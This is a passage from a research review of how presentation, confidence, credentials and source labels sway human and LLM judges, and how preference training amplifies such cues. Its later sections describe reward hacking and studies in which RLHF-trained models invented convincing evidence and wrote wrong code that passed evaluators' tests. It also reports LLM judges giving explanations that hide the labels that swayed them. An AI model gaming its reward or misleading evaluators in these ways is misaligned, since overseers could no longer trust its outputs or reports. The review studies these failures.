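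Oppenheimer attributes this to processing fluency, with readers treating their own difficulty as a sign of a poor author. In his last experiment, the essay was hard to read because the printer was obviously low on toner. Readers then stopped holding the difficulty against the author, and even overcompensated by judging the essay more favourably. His samples were small groups of students, and research on hard-to-read print has had at least one prominent failure to replicate, so the experiments on wording are more useful here.

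Eriksson added an equation to the end of an abstract and left the rest as readable as before, so readers could skip the equation and still give the author credit for it. Oppenheimer's thesaurus substitutions made the same content harder to read. The neuroscience experiments are closer to Eriksson's, since they added easily readable material that looked like further evidence. If this distinction is right, the councillor's report probably gains from a chapter of equations that she can skip, but would lose if its summary were as hard to read. Nobody has tested both changes on the same text, so this is a conjecture.

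### Empty sentences and the guru effect

A sentence can be easy to read and still have no clear meaning. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) asked people to rate the profundity of grammatical sentences made from randomly arranged buzzwords, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". People who were less reflective, or weaker with words and numbers, tended to find them more profound. The researchers also concluded that a general bias towards accepting statements as true may play an important part in these judgements, according to the University of Bath's *The pseudo, the profound and the pseudo-profound* (2015).

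A reader with that bias may still distinguish sense from nonsense as well as a reader without it. Suppose one reader rates a nonsense sentence 3 out of 5 for profundity and a meaningful saying 4, while another rates them 1 and 2. Both rate the saying one point higher, but a test containing only nonsense would make the first reader seem far more gullible. For this reason, Pennycook and colleagues included meaningful motivational quotations in later experiments, and people rated them as more profound than the nonsense.

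Readers sometimes admire what they don't understand, which the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber called the *guru effect* in 2010. He argued that a writer who demands effort implies that it will be worthwhile. If a reader trusts the writer but can't find a clear meaning, she may conclude that the idea is too deep for her rather than that there isn't one. Readers who have struggled with a text can then praise it, and others take the praise as evidence of depth. Each new admirer makes it harder to say that the text is empty. Sperber's argument is theoretical, and he reports no experiment.

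The individual part of his argument can be written as a calculation. Suppose a text is either deep, ordinary or empty. From a trusted writer, the reader expects 30% deep texts, 65% ordinary ones and 5% empty ones. From a distrusted writer, she expects 5% deep texts, 65% ordinary ones and 30% empty ones. If she doubts her own ability, she expects to fail to follow 80% of deep texts, 80% of empty ones and 10% of ordinary ones. A confident reader differs only in expecting to fail with 20% of deep texts. Bayes' rule then gives what each reader should conclude after failing to follow a text:

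| Writer and reader | Chance that the text is deep, before and after | Chance that it is empty, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted writer, self-doubting reader | 30% → 70% | 5% → 12% |
| Trusted writer, confident reader | 30% → 36% | 5% → 24% |
| Distrusted writer, self-doubting reader | 5% → 12% | 30% → 70% |
| Distrusted writer, confident reader | 5% → 3% | 30% → 76% |

In this example, obscurity improves the reader's overall impression only when she trusts the writer and doubts her own ability to understand. A confident reader would expect to understand a deep text, so she would take obscurity as a sign of emptiness even from a writer she trusts. A reader who distrusts the writer would expect most of his obscure texts to be empty, even if she doubts herself. The self-doubting reader's judgment is rational given her expectations, and it goes wrong only if they are wrong, for example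 if she trusts a writer whose work is often empty.

The experiments only partly support the guru effect. Eriksson's equation impressed people from fields with less mathematics, who had more reason to doubt themselves. The neuroscience effect similarly fades with expertise, but those explanations weren't obscure, and plain references to the brain worked as well as technical ones. The guru effect therefore can't explain the neuroscience findings, which are the best replicated in this area. Oppenheimer's Descartes experiment is a more direct problem, since the complex translation should have done better when readers knew that a famous philosopher had written the passage. The reason may be that his readers could still follow it with some effort, whereas Sperber's argument concerns text that readers can't follow at all. A convincing test would vary the writer's reputation, the reader's confidence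 and the obscurity of the text together.

### Machine judges and impressive research ideas

The largest comparable test for machines is SciStyleBench, the source of the rewritten research ideas of Ji and colleagues. It contains 15 versions of each of 600 ideas. Three are controls: the original, a paraphrase and a plain version. Six change only the style, for example by making the idea sound grander, more confident or more novel. The other six change the substance, for example by removing support, adding a logical flaw or adding useful detail, and some of these also use impressive wording. The benchmark tests whether grand language can make up for weak content, but it isn't a machine version of the neuroscience experiments because its styles are promotional rather than technical.

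The judges scored every version in three settings: without any literature, with a fixed selection of papers from the field, and with the titles and abstracts of 50 papers retrieved for that idea. These are averages for four general-purpose models, worked out from Ji and colleagues' results:

| Literature supplied | Average change in score with style | Scored the stronger idea higher | Scored the stronger idea higher when the weaker one had impressive wording |
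|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 points | 54% | 58% |
| Fixed selection | 0.64 points | 53% | 55% |
| Retrieved for the idea | 0.32 points | 44% | 53% |

Giving the judges retrieved papers more than halved the effect of style on their scores, but most of that improvement came from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose average score change with style fell from 1.35 points to 0.17. For the other three models, the reduction was 28%. The judges also became worse at recognising stronger ideas. DeepSeek-V3.2's average change fell from 0.49 to 0.20, but the share of comparisons in which it scored the stronger idea higher also fell, from 76% to 40%, so its scores had become less sensitive to quality as well as style. Relevant literature might help a judge decide whether an idea is new, but it doesn't reveal flaws in the idea's logic.

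Ji and colleagues calculate the change in score by subtracting the paraphrase's score from each restyled version's score and averaging the absolute differences. This measure can't distinguish a judge that always rewards grand language from one that always punishes it, and it counts random variation in scoring as an effect of style. The shortlists are easier to interpret. Changing the style replaced 4.6% of the ideas in a top five and 15.9% of those in a top thirty, which is about five ideas. A funder who could pay for only the top few would be affected less than one drawing up a longer list.

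The averages in the table suggest that these judges' main weakness was in recognising substance, although the paper's title says that style wins. The models failed to score the stronger idea higher in about half of the comparisons, and impressive wording on the weaker idea didn't make this worse. Accuracy rose slightly with such wording, but this shouldn't be taken as evidence that hype backfires, because the two columns use somewhat different pairs of ideas. Greater size didn't solve the problem, since Qwen3.5-27B did worse than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B in all three settings when wording and substance conflicted.

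In the closest human experiment, people chose the good explanation on 63.5% of trials when neither explanation mentioned neuroscience, and on 51.7% when only the bad one did. The embellished score was about 12 percentage points lower, whereas the models did no better without embellishment. The models' overall average for choosing a plain strong idea over an impressive weak one was 55.4%, close to people's 51.7%, with ties counted as failures in both figures. The materials differ too much to rank people against machines, but similar scores can arise because a judge sees the difference in quality and is distracted from it, or because the judge often doesn't see it.

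Expertise also seems less dependable in machines than in people. People trained in neuroscience stopped rewarding irrelevant neuroscience. OpenReviewer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training on scientific reviews, scored the plain strong idea above the impressive weak one 61% of the time when it had no literature to consult, compared with 1% for the original model. With the fixed selection of papers, OpenReviewer never did so, while the original model did so 9% of the time.

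### Invented references and unsound papers

References make a text look researched, and a writer can easily invent them. In 2024, Guiming Chen and colleagues added invented references to one of two answers and counted how often judges switched their preference to it. Both human and LLM judges were susceptible, to varying degrees.

Yifan Ding and colleagues reported in 2025 that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they may have been more sceptical to begin with, so checking didn't necessarily lower their trust. A reader who doesn't know the subject may be unable to check an equation but can still find out whether a cited paper exists.

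Whole papers can mislead reviewers as well. Eriksson recalls that Alan Sokal, a mathematical physicist, submitted a deliberately obscure and nonsensical article to *Social Text*, whose editors published it in 1996. The case fits Sperber's account, since the editors had some reason to trust a physicist writing about physics and to doubt their own grasp of it. But it is a single case, and nobody submitted the same nonsense in plain language for comparison.

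In 2025, Fengqing Jiang and colleagues tested LLM reviewers on machine-written papers that reported fabricated results. The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance. In these cases they noticed the problem but gave it too little weight, so a reader who looked only at the score would have missed the warning in the review.

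## Confidence, credentials and source labels

The editors who published Sokal's nonsense knew who had written it, and his being a physicist may have influenced them more than his prose did. An author's name, degree and employer are the same on everything he writes, while length, headings and equations vary. Details about the author can therefore help the councillor choose between two consultants, but they can't help her tell one consultant's good report from his bad one. She also sees them on the cover before she starts reading, so they can affect how she reads the rest. Confidence is partly a cue in the text and partly a cue about the author, because it shows in the wording but readers take it as information about how much the author knows.

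### Confidence when errors are costly

A confident tone can be a costly signal if speakers lose something when they turn out to be wrong. Suppose an adviser who sounds certain gains 10 units of influence but loses 40 if a client later catches an error. A well-informed adviser is wrong 10% of the time and a badly informed one 50%. If clients catch every error, sounding certain is worth 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 6 to the well-informed adviser and 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −10 to the badly informed one, who should therefore hedge. Clients can then learn something from tone. If they catch only one error in five, sounding certain is worth 9.2 and 6, so both advisers do it and clients learn nothing from tone. With these numbers, tone separates the two only if clients catch more than half of all errors. The councillor's consultants face a much smaller risk of being caught, since the flood that would expose a bad forecast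 may come after they retire.

In 2004, the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone showed people two fictional financial advisers' estimates of the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was well calibrated, meaning the stocks he gave a 70% chance rose about 70% of the time. The other was no better at telling which stocks would rise, but his figures were more extreme than his record justified. Most people preferred the overconfident adviser and thought he knew more. Price and Stone called this the *confidence heuristic*.

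Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found in 2007 that learning of an error can reverse people's preference for confident witnesses. In their experiments, people read testimony from witnesses who were more or less confident about a detail that turned out to be wrong. The confident witnesses lost more credibility from the error and could then seem less credible than the hesitant ones.

Bayes' rule supports that reaction. Suppose a listener suspects that a speaker is right only 70% of the time, whatever he claims. If he claimed to be 99% sure, a single error is 30 times as likely if her suspicion is correct as it is if his claim is. If he claimed 75%, the error is only 1.2 times as likely, so she learns almost nothing from it. One clear error in a trial is also easy to notice, whereas only someone who keeps count will notice that a forecaster who says 90% is right 70% of the time. After ten such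 forecasts, three of them wrong, a listener who began undecided between those two rates should be 82% sure that he is overclaiming. That may be why people in the stock experiment didn't hold the forecaster's overconfidence against him.

Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun tested both situations in 2013. When people learned how accurate the advisers had been, confidence helped the accurate ones, but confident advisers who were often wrong got low credibility ratings. When this information was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying performance data on confident advisers. This is a problem for the signalling argument, because confidence stays informative only if people check accuracy, and here confidence made them less willing to check. The finding resembles Nguyen's worry that a feeling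 of clarity stops people from inquiring further.

### Choosing between two experts

The councillor has two reports that recommend different schemes, and both sets of engineers may sound sure of themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. A novice, in his sense, has no opinions in the field that she trusts enough to choose between the experts. Scientists are better placed because they can check their colleagues' claims against what they already know, then rely on those who pass to judge others.

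Some philosophers argue that people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. As Goldman points out, that principle can't help a novice when two experts contradict each other, because the novice can't believe both. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the novice can assess either the question itself or the people answering it. Goldman and most of those who followed him chose to assess the people, since the experts' training gives them a large advantage on the question. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who didn't see the crime but can still find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight.

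Goldman proposes five kinds of evidence that people could use to judge experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records. Presentation can imitate each of them to some extent.

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's arguments are sound, but she can watch experts debate. If one engineer raises an objection and the other never answers it, that counts against the one who stayed silent. Goldman treats this as indirect evidence and warns that quick, smooth answers may come from practice at debating. She also has trouble telling a real answer from one that only sounds like an answer. The LLM judges that accepted wrong answers after seeing the reasoning for them had the same trouble, although they knew far more than a novice.

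Credentials are based on the judgments of people who were able to assess the expert, such as examiners. Claiming a false degree is risky because anyone can check with the university. It's much easier to use a real credential outside its field, for example by putting a professor of structural engineering on the cover of a report about rainfall. A firm's reputation is also shared by all its staff, including whoever wrote the report being judged.

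An expert's interests matter because someone who profits from embankments has a reason to recommend one. He can hide this without lying by leaving out who pays him, and a novice who doesn't ask will see nothing wrong. Knowing the consultants' interests also helps the councillor choose between them only if those interests differ, and both consultants might hope to win the construction contract.

Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can use one without the expert's knowledge because some claims become easy to check with time. Only an astronomer can work out that a certain town will have an eclipse a century from now, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right probably knows something, even if nobody else can follow the method. The usual way to imitate a good track record is to report selectively.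 A firm that has built ten flood schemes, five of which failed, can fill a brochure with the other five. The councillor would need a full list from someone other than the firm.

### Counting experts

The agreement of other experts seems like the simplest of the five to use. If nine hydrologists favour the embankment and one favours the culvert, she could go with the nine. Goldman objects that the extra opinions may add little or nothing, depending on how those experts reached them. What matters is whether another expert is more likely to agree with the first one if he is right than if he is wrong:

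weight of the agreement = P(she agrees | he is right) ÷ P(she agrees | he is wrong)

A disciple who believes whatever his guru tells him will agree whether the guru is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the agreement of a thousand such disciples adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

Most experts fall somewhere between disciples and fully independent judges, since they read the same journals and often had the same teachers. Suppose each is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question. One expert's word takes an undecided listener to 70% confidence, and the agreement of one independent colleague takes her to 84%. If the colleagues instead copy the first expert nine times out of ten and otherwise think for themselves, each will agree with him 97% of the time when he is right and 93% of the time when he is wrong. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that he is right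 by only 0.97 ÷ 0.93, or about 1.04, so ten such colleagues take her only to 78%. It would take about twenty to match one independent colleague. A colleague who disagreed would count as much as an independent one, because he could have disagreed only by thinking for himself.

A list of endorsements is easy to produce, but it is hard to interpret because it shows how many experts agree and not how they came to agree. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he holds that dependent opinions can sometimes add support. He argues that Goldman's formal argument that they never do rests on an illegitimate assumption.

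The principle can fail in simple cases. People who know nothing about floods and simply follow an expert still have to choose which one to follow. Suppose each of three such people has a 60% chance of picking the better of two experts, and they choose independently. If all three pick the same expert, a listener who was undecided should be 77% confident that this expert is the better one. This works only if the three had evidence she lacks, such as experience of working with both experts. If they chose the firm with the nicer maps, they have only repeated her own first impression.

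### One manuscript under three names

Peer reviewers are experts and have the whole paper in front of them, so they should need an author's name much less than a novice does. In an experiment reported in 2022, Jürgen Huber and colleagues tested this by inviting more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and an early-career researcher. Some reviewers saw only the laureate's name, some saw only his co-author's, and some saw neither.

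| Name on the paper | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureate | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Early-career researcher | 65% |

More researchers also agreed to review the paper when the invitation named the laureate. The figures in the table come from reviewers whose invitations named no author, so the laureate's name can't have distorted the comparison by influencing who took part.

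It is reasonable to expect a better paper from a Nobel laureate, and to go by names when choosing which of fifty papers to read. But a journal asks reviewers to report on the content, and the editor often knows who the authors are already. If both the editor and the reviewers give credit for the name, it counts twice. The experiment can't show which group of reviewers was right about the paper. It also used only one pair of names, so some of the gap could come from other things those names suggested, such as where the authors came from.

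### Labels shown to LLM judges

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) gave LLM judges invented information about who wrote a text and when. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better text in each pair and briefly explained why. The texts were 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations by Reddit users, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a test of creative writing. The prompt attributed each text to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source. In other runs, it dated each text to 1950 or 2025. The judges then compared each pair again with the two labels swapped.

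On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer had the expert label and the other had an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. That is a difference of 18 percentage points, compared with 7 for a plain human label. Dates had a larger effect on GPT-4o, which chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was the newer one and 42% when it was the older one. For Gemini, the figures were 58% and 42%. Several other differences were only 3 to 5 points, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs, and the paper reports no significance tests. The expert label is also the least tested, with results for only one model and one set of questions.

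Some preference for the newer answer is defensible, because an explanation of genetics from 1950 would leave out a lot. Stories don't go out of date in the same way, and dates affected both judges less on stories, by 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. Still, a judge that can read the whole answer can look for outdated claims directly instead of relying on the date.

*The Judge Who Never Admits*, by the same researchers and two colleagues, extended the experiment to six models and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. For stories, the table shows how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first story when it had the favoured label.

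| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

A difference of 74 points means swapping the labels changed at least 74 of Qwen's 100 verdicts. Date labels shifted Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories by 71 points, so the effect of dates is hard to explain as a sensible concern about outdated facts. Labels for gender and ethnicity had small effects that went in both directions. Developers may have trained models specifically not to respond to gender and ethnicity, though the experiment can't show that. Averaged over all labels and judges, the shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers, so labels mattered somewhat more where quality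 is a matter of taste.

### Human and AI labels on health advice

People respond to similar labels, and one experiment gave people and models the same task. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, took human professionals' answers to health questions and had GPT-4o write others of similar length and format. They labelled the answers "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated", regardless of their real source. Forty people without medical training each read 12 answers and rated their trust in each one from 1 to 5.

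| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written by professionals | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Labelling an answer as human-written raised trust by 0.13 points on average, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Actual authorship had a larger effect, with GPT-4o's answers trusted 0.23 points more than the professionals'. So when answers were labelled correctly, people trusted GPT-4o's more, despite preferring the human label. Sun, Ma and colleagues also found preferences for the human label and for AI-written answers in a survey of 142 people and a laboratory study of 40. Neither preference shows which answers deserved more trust, because the ratings measured trust and not medical accuracy.

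All eight LLM judges in the experiment also gave higher ratings to answers labeled as human, though the difference wasn't statistically reliable for every model. They too preferred the answers GPT-4o wrote.

Eye-tracking showed that people looked more at the label when it was human and more at the answer when the label was "AI-Generated". An AI label may therefore make people read more carefully, although the study didn't test whether they noticed more mistakes. Sun and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in six open models by measuring attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. Per word, the label got more attention than the answer, especially when it was the human label. They interpret this as a parallel with human readers. But a meaningless placeholder in the same position got even more attention than the real labels, so attention to a label doesn't show that the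 model treats it as a sign of reliability.

In contrast, *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels influenced 505 people judging whether arguments were fallacious, while the verdicts of GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed comparatively stable. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also among the judges in the health experiment, so newer models don't simply ignore labels. The difference may come from the task. A capable reader can find a fallacy in the text, but a reader who can't examine any medical evidence has little besides the author to go on. Similarly, GPT-6 Sol was right to follow track records in the experiment by Zhang, Jiang and Lu, where the two reports conflicted and track records were the relevant evidence.

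### Rating news outlets by name

The researchers in the label experiments made up the labels, so the labels could only mislead a judge, but real names often carry information. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, had six models classify 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. They compared the results with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites against set criteria. Depending on the model, the models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rates unreliable. They did worse on the sites it rates reliable, of which Llama 4 Maverick called 35% unreliable and GPT-4o mini 32%. The models were more likely to make this mistake with right-leaning outlets.

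Loru and colleagues then gave the models only each site's web address. Gemini's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 without it. GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. A model can therefore perform almost as well without the site's content, presumably because its training text included a lot about these outlets.

This may be a reasonable way to rate an outlet, since its reputation partly reflects its past reliability, but it would be a poor way to rate a particular article, because good outlets publish bad articles too. Loru and colleagues conclude more broadly that models may replace reasoning about evidence with statistical associations. The test with web addresses doesn't establish that, because a model might rely on memorized information when given only an address and still use the page's content when given the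 page, as Gemini's improvement suggests.

They also compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 people who followed the same procedure on Italian news sites. Each chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both put factual accuracy first. Gemini usually ranked openness about ownership in its top three, while people often ranked it last and gave more importance to professional writing and the absence of manipulative language. People's verdicts had no clear relation to NewsGuard's. Gemini identified all the unreliable sites but was far too strict with the others. These results are rough because the comparison covered only 27 sites. The rankings also reflect what Gemini and the participants said should matter, which may differ from what decided their verdicts.

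### Stated reasons as evidence

In the experiments with invented labels, researchers can check directly whether a judge's explanation mentions a label that affected its verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, none of the explanations mentioned the label. They credited the chosen text with qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness, even when swapping the label had changed the choice. In the larger experiment, the judges mentioned the label in about 10% of explanations for factual answers and 2% for stories.

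Two models account for most of those mentions. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations and Gemma-3-27B in 58%. Both also mentioned dates often, but dates still shifted their verdicts by 32 and 37 points, so a judge can mention a cue and still be swayed by it. Qwen mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for factual answers, although swapping that label changed its choices by only 3 points. The explanations therefore don't reliably show which cues affected a verdict.

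The prompt may have encouraged this. The judge's instructions were to consider correctness and clarity, so citing the author's age in an explanation would have shown that it had broken them. The judge also had to give its verdict before its reason. Because a language model writes its output in order, the written reason could not have influenced the verdict. Requiring evidence before a verdict would at least remove that problem. None of this makes the explanations more trustworthy, and their unreliability weakens other research that depends on such explanations. Loru and colleagues, for instance, had models list the keywords behind their ratings. Such lists show which words a model associates with reliable outlets, but not which ones decided a rating.

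People don't always do better. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. When asked why, no shoppers mentioned position, and almost all denied it could have had any effect.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Otherwise they explained their choice as usual, and some cited features that only the wrong photograph had, such as earrings. Those explanations can't have described the original decision. The experiment shows that people can invent reasons without realising it, but not how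 often they do so when nobody has tricked them.

People are partly aware of the cues they use. In 1992, Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty used the lens model approach to estimate how much weight people gave each cue, then showed each person a set of these weightings. Many could pick out their own, which suggests that people know more about how they judge than they can put into words. These experiments used very different tasks from those given to LLM judges, so they can't show whether people or models report their cues more accurately. For both, an explanation is weak evidence of what caused a verdict. If the councillor says that the firm's name didn't affect her choice, she may be sincere but wrong.

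## Producers trained or selected to win approval

In most of the experiments so far, the work existed before anyone judged it, so a judge who favoured headings might pick the wrong item but didn't affect how the next one was written. When producers learn from verdicts, the judge's preferences shape later work. If the councillor keeps hiring firms whose reports have coloured maps, firms will draw more maps. Developers who use preference training deliberately put a language model through the same process, with many thousands of verdicts.

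### How training amplifies a cue

Preference training can amplify a slight preference. If raters choose answers with headings a little more often, the reward model will score those answers slightly higher. After many rounds of training, nearly every answer may have headings, even two-sentence replies in which the raters might not have wanted them.

A cue can change a lot even if it has little weight in the reward. Take an invented reward in which S is substance and P is presentation:

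reward = S + ½P

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a small amount of training moves the average of each feature roughly in proportion to its covariance with the reward, measured among the model's answers to the same question. The covariance is large if the feature varies a lot and high values of it go with high rewards. Presentation is easier to improve than substance because a model can easily write an answer with or without headings, but it rarely finds a much better argument. Suppose the reward is substance plus half of presentation, and the model's answers have a standard deviation of 1 in substance and 2 in presentation, with the two uncorrelated. The covariance with the reward is then 1 for substance and ½ × 2² = 2 for presentation, so presentation rises about twice as fast even though it has half the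 weight.

Substance still improves in that case. It can fall if polish competes with it, for example because a closing summary takes up room that the argument needed. Suppose that substance and presentation have a correlation of −0.6. Suppose also that later in training the model already uses the best arguments it knows, so that the standard deviation of substance has dropped to 0.5. These are the changes from a small amount of training, in arbitrary units:

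| | Substance | Presentation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance and presentation unrelated | +1.00 | +2.00 | +2.00 |
| They compete, early in training | +0.40 | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| They compete, later in training | −0.05 | +1.40 | +0.65 |

Substance starts to fall once its standard deviation drops below 0.6, but the reward keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would miss the decline.

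Training can also make bad answers common if they were at first too rare for anyone to notice that the reward model overrates them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and the rest to an irrelevant feature, on which the answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Their rewards are therefore 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. If the third answer is rare at first, the reward model looks accurate because it ranks the two common answers correctly. With enough training on this reward, the third answer becomes the most common, even though it is the worst.

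Wang and colleagues tested the covariance rule by altering a reward model. They made eight copies that gave more or less credit for headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources, and kept one unaltered copy as a control. After recording their predictions, they continued training six versions of a small language model with each of the nine copies. With two of the altered copies, answers grew until 30% and 48% of them hit the length limit, and the researchers left both copies out of the main analysis. For the other six altered copies, the rule correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes on which its forecasts agreed across the six language model versions. It also accounted for 82% of the changes in headings, lists and length.

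A simpler forecast, based only on how much credit each feature earned on its own, accounted for 50% and failed mainly on length. Wang and colleagues think this is because copies that gave more credit for headings also gave more to the long answers containing them, so rewarding headings also made answers longer. But more formatting doesn't always mean lower quality. When the researchers switched to better reward models, answers became longer and more heavily formatted than under the old one, and stronger reward models also rated them higher.

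### When the reward rises and quality doesn't

Researchers call it *over-optimisation* when training keeps raising the reward after true quality has stopped improving. Most later work starts from the measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller ones, either by training or by generating n answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. The large model's score, which they called the gold reward, rose at first and later fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

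Two formulas fitted the gold reward:

keeping the best of n answers: gold reward = d(α − βd)

training: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's (the square root of their Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence), and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. By the first formula, quality peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it also held for values up to 60,000.

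Random error in the reward can't explain the fall in quality. Gao and colleagues derive that under such error, as in the earlier formula for the best-looking item, a high score overstates quality but higher scores still mean higher quality on average. For quality to fall, the errors must be related to what the training favours, as they are when polish competes with substance. The experiment is also limited because its gold reward came from a model trained on human ratings. If the raters favoured longer answers, the gold reward was probably higher for them too, and true quality may have peaked earlier than the gold reward did.

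Preference training without a separate reward model also leads to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula describing over-optimisation with a reward model also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4 judging quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

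Quality doesn't always fall, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that overrates every answer by the same amount is harmless, since it still ranks the answers correctly. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), quality levelled off. In one run it peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat, so almost none of the later gain in reward improved quality. The paper attributes this to a penalty that developers commonly add to keep a model close to its original behaviour. With a looser penalty, quality fell somewhat.

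The same paper compared answers of nearly equal quality that got very different rewards, to find which features the reward model favored. The high-reward answers tended to have structured formatting, bulleted key points, closing summaries, lists of external resources, and disclaimers. Self-praise was rare, and no answer contained text addressed to the grader. The favored features are ordinary in a tidy answer, which may be why nobody objects to them when looking at a single answer.

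The damage was much larger in *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a model trained on legal questions. Its answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points, as it went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4. The paper calls this behaviour strategic abstention, which suggests that part of the loss came from the model avoiding a commitment rather than arguing for the wrong side.

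Developers can collect new ratings and retrain the reward model as the language model changes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last. Short trial runs can also mislead. Wang and colleagues ranked their altered reward models by how far reward exceeded quality, and the ranking at about step 25 was nearly the reverse of that at step 200.

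### The dispute over whether training misleads evaluators

Some faults in a reward model lead to answers that any reader would reject, such as absurdly long ones. It is worse if training makes wrong answers more convincing to the people who check them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that standard preference training does this, and other researchers have since challenged its evidence.

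In Wen and colleagues' reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct judgments and didn't tell them whether an output came from the model before or after preference training.

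For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written roughly two simple tests per program.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | Wrong outputs accepted, after training | Rise in overall approval |
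|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Acceptance of wrong outputs rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, which the abstract reports as percentages. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, it defended one answer throughout and invented more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one example, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the official tests, but rejected the earlier model's, which passed 58.3%.

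In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that faults in the setup may explain much of this. In the reading task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it. The language model saw only the beginning of the passage during training, and GPT-4o estimated that about 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. In terms of the invented reward, the weight on substance was close to zero, and the model had little chance of improving it anyway. When the critics repeated the original training, the model ended up answering with the same letter about 98% of the time.

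They then repaired the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, which required a newer language model that could handle longer texts. They also had the language model reason before answering and gave the reward model new instructions. Accuracy rose from about half to over 70%, and the reward rose too.

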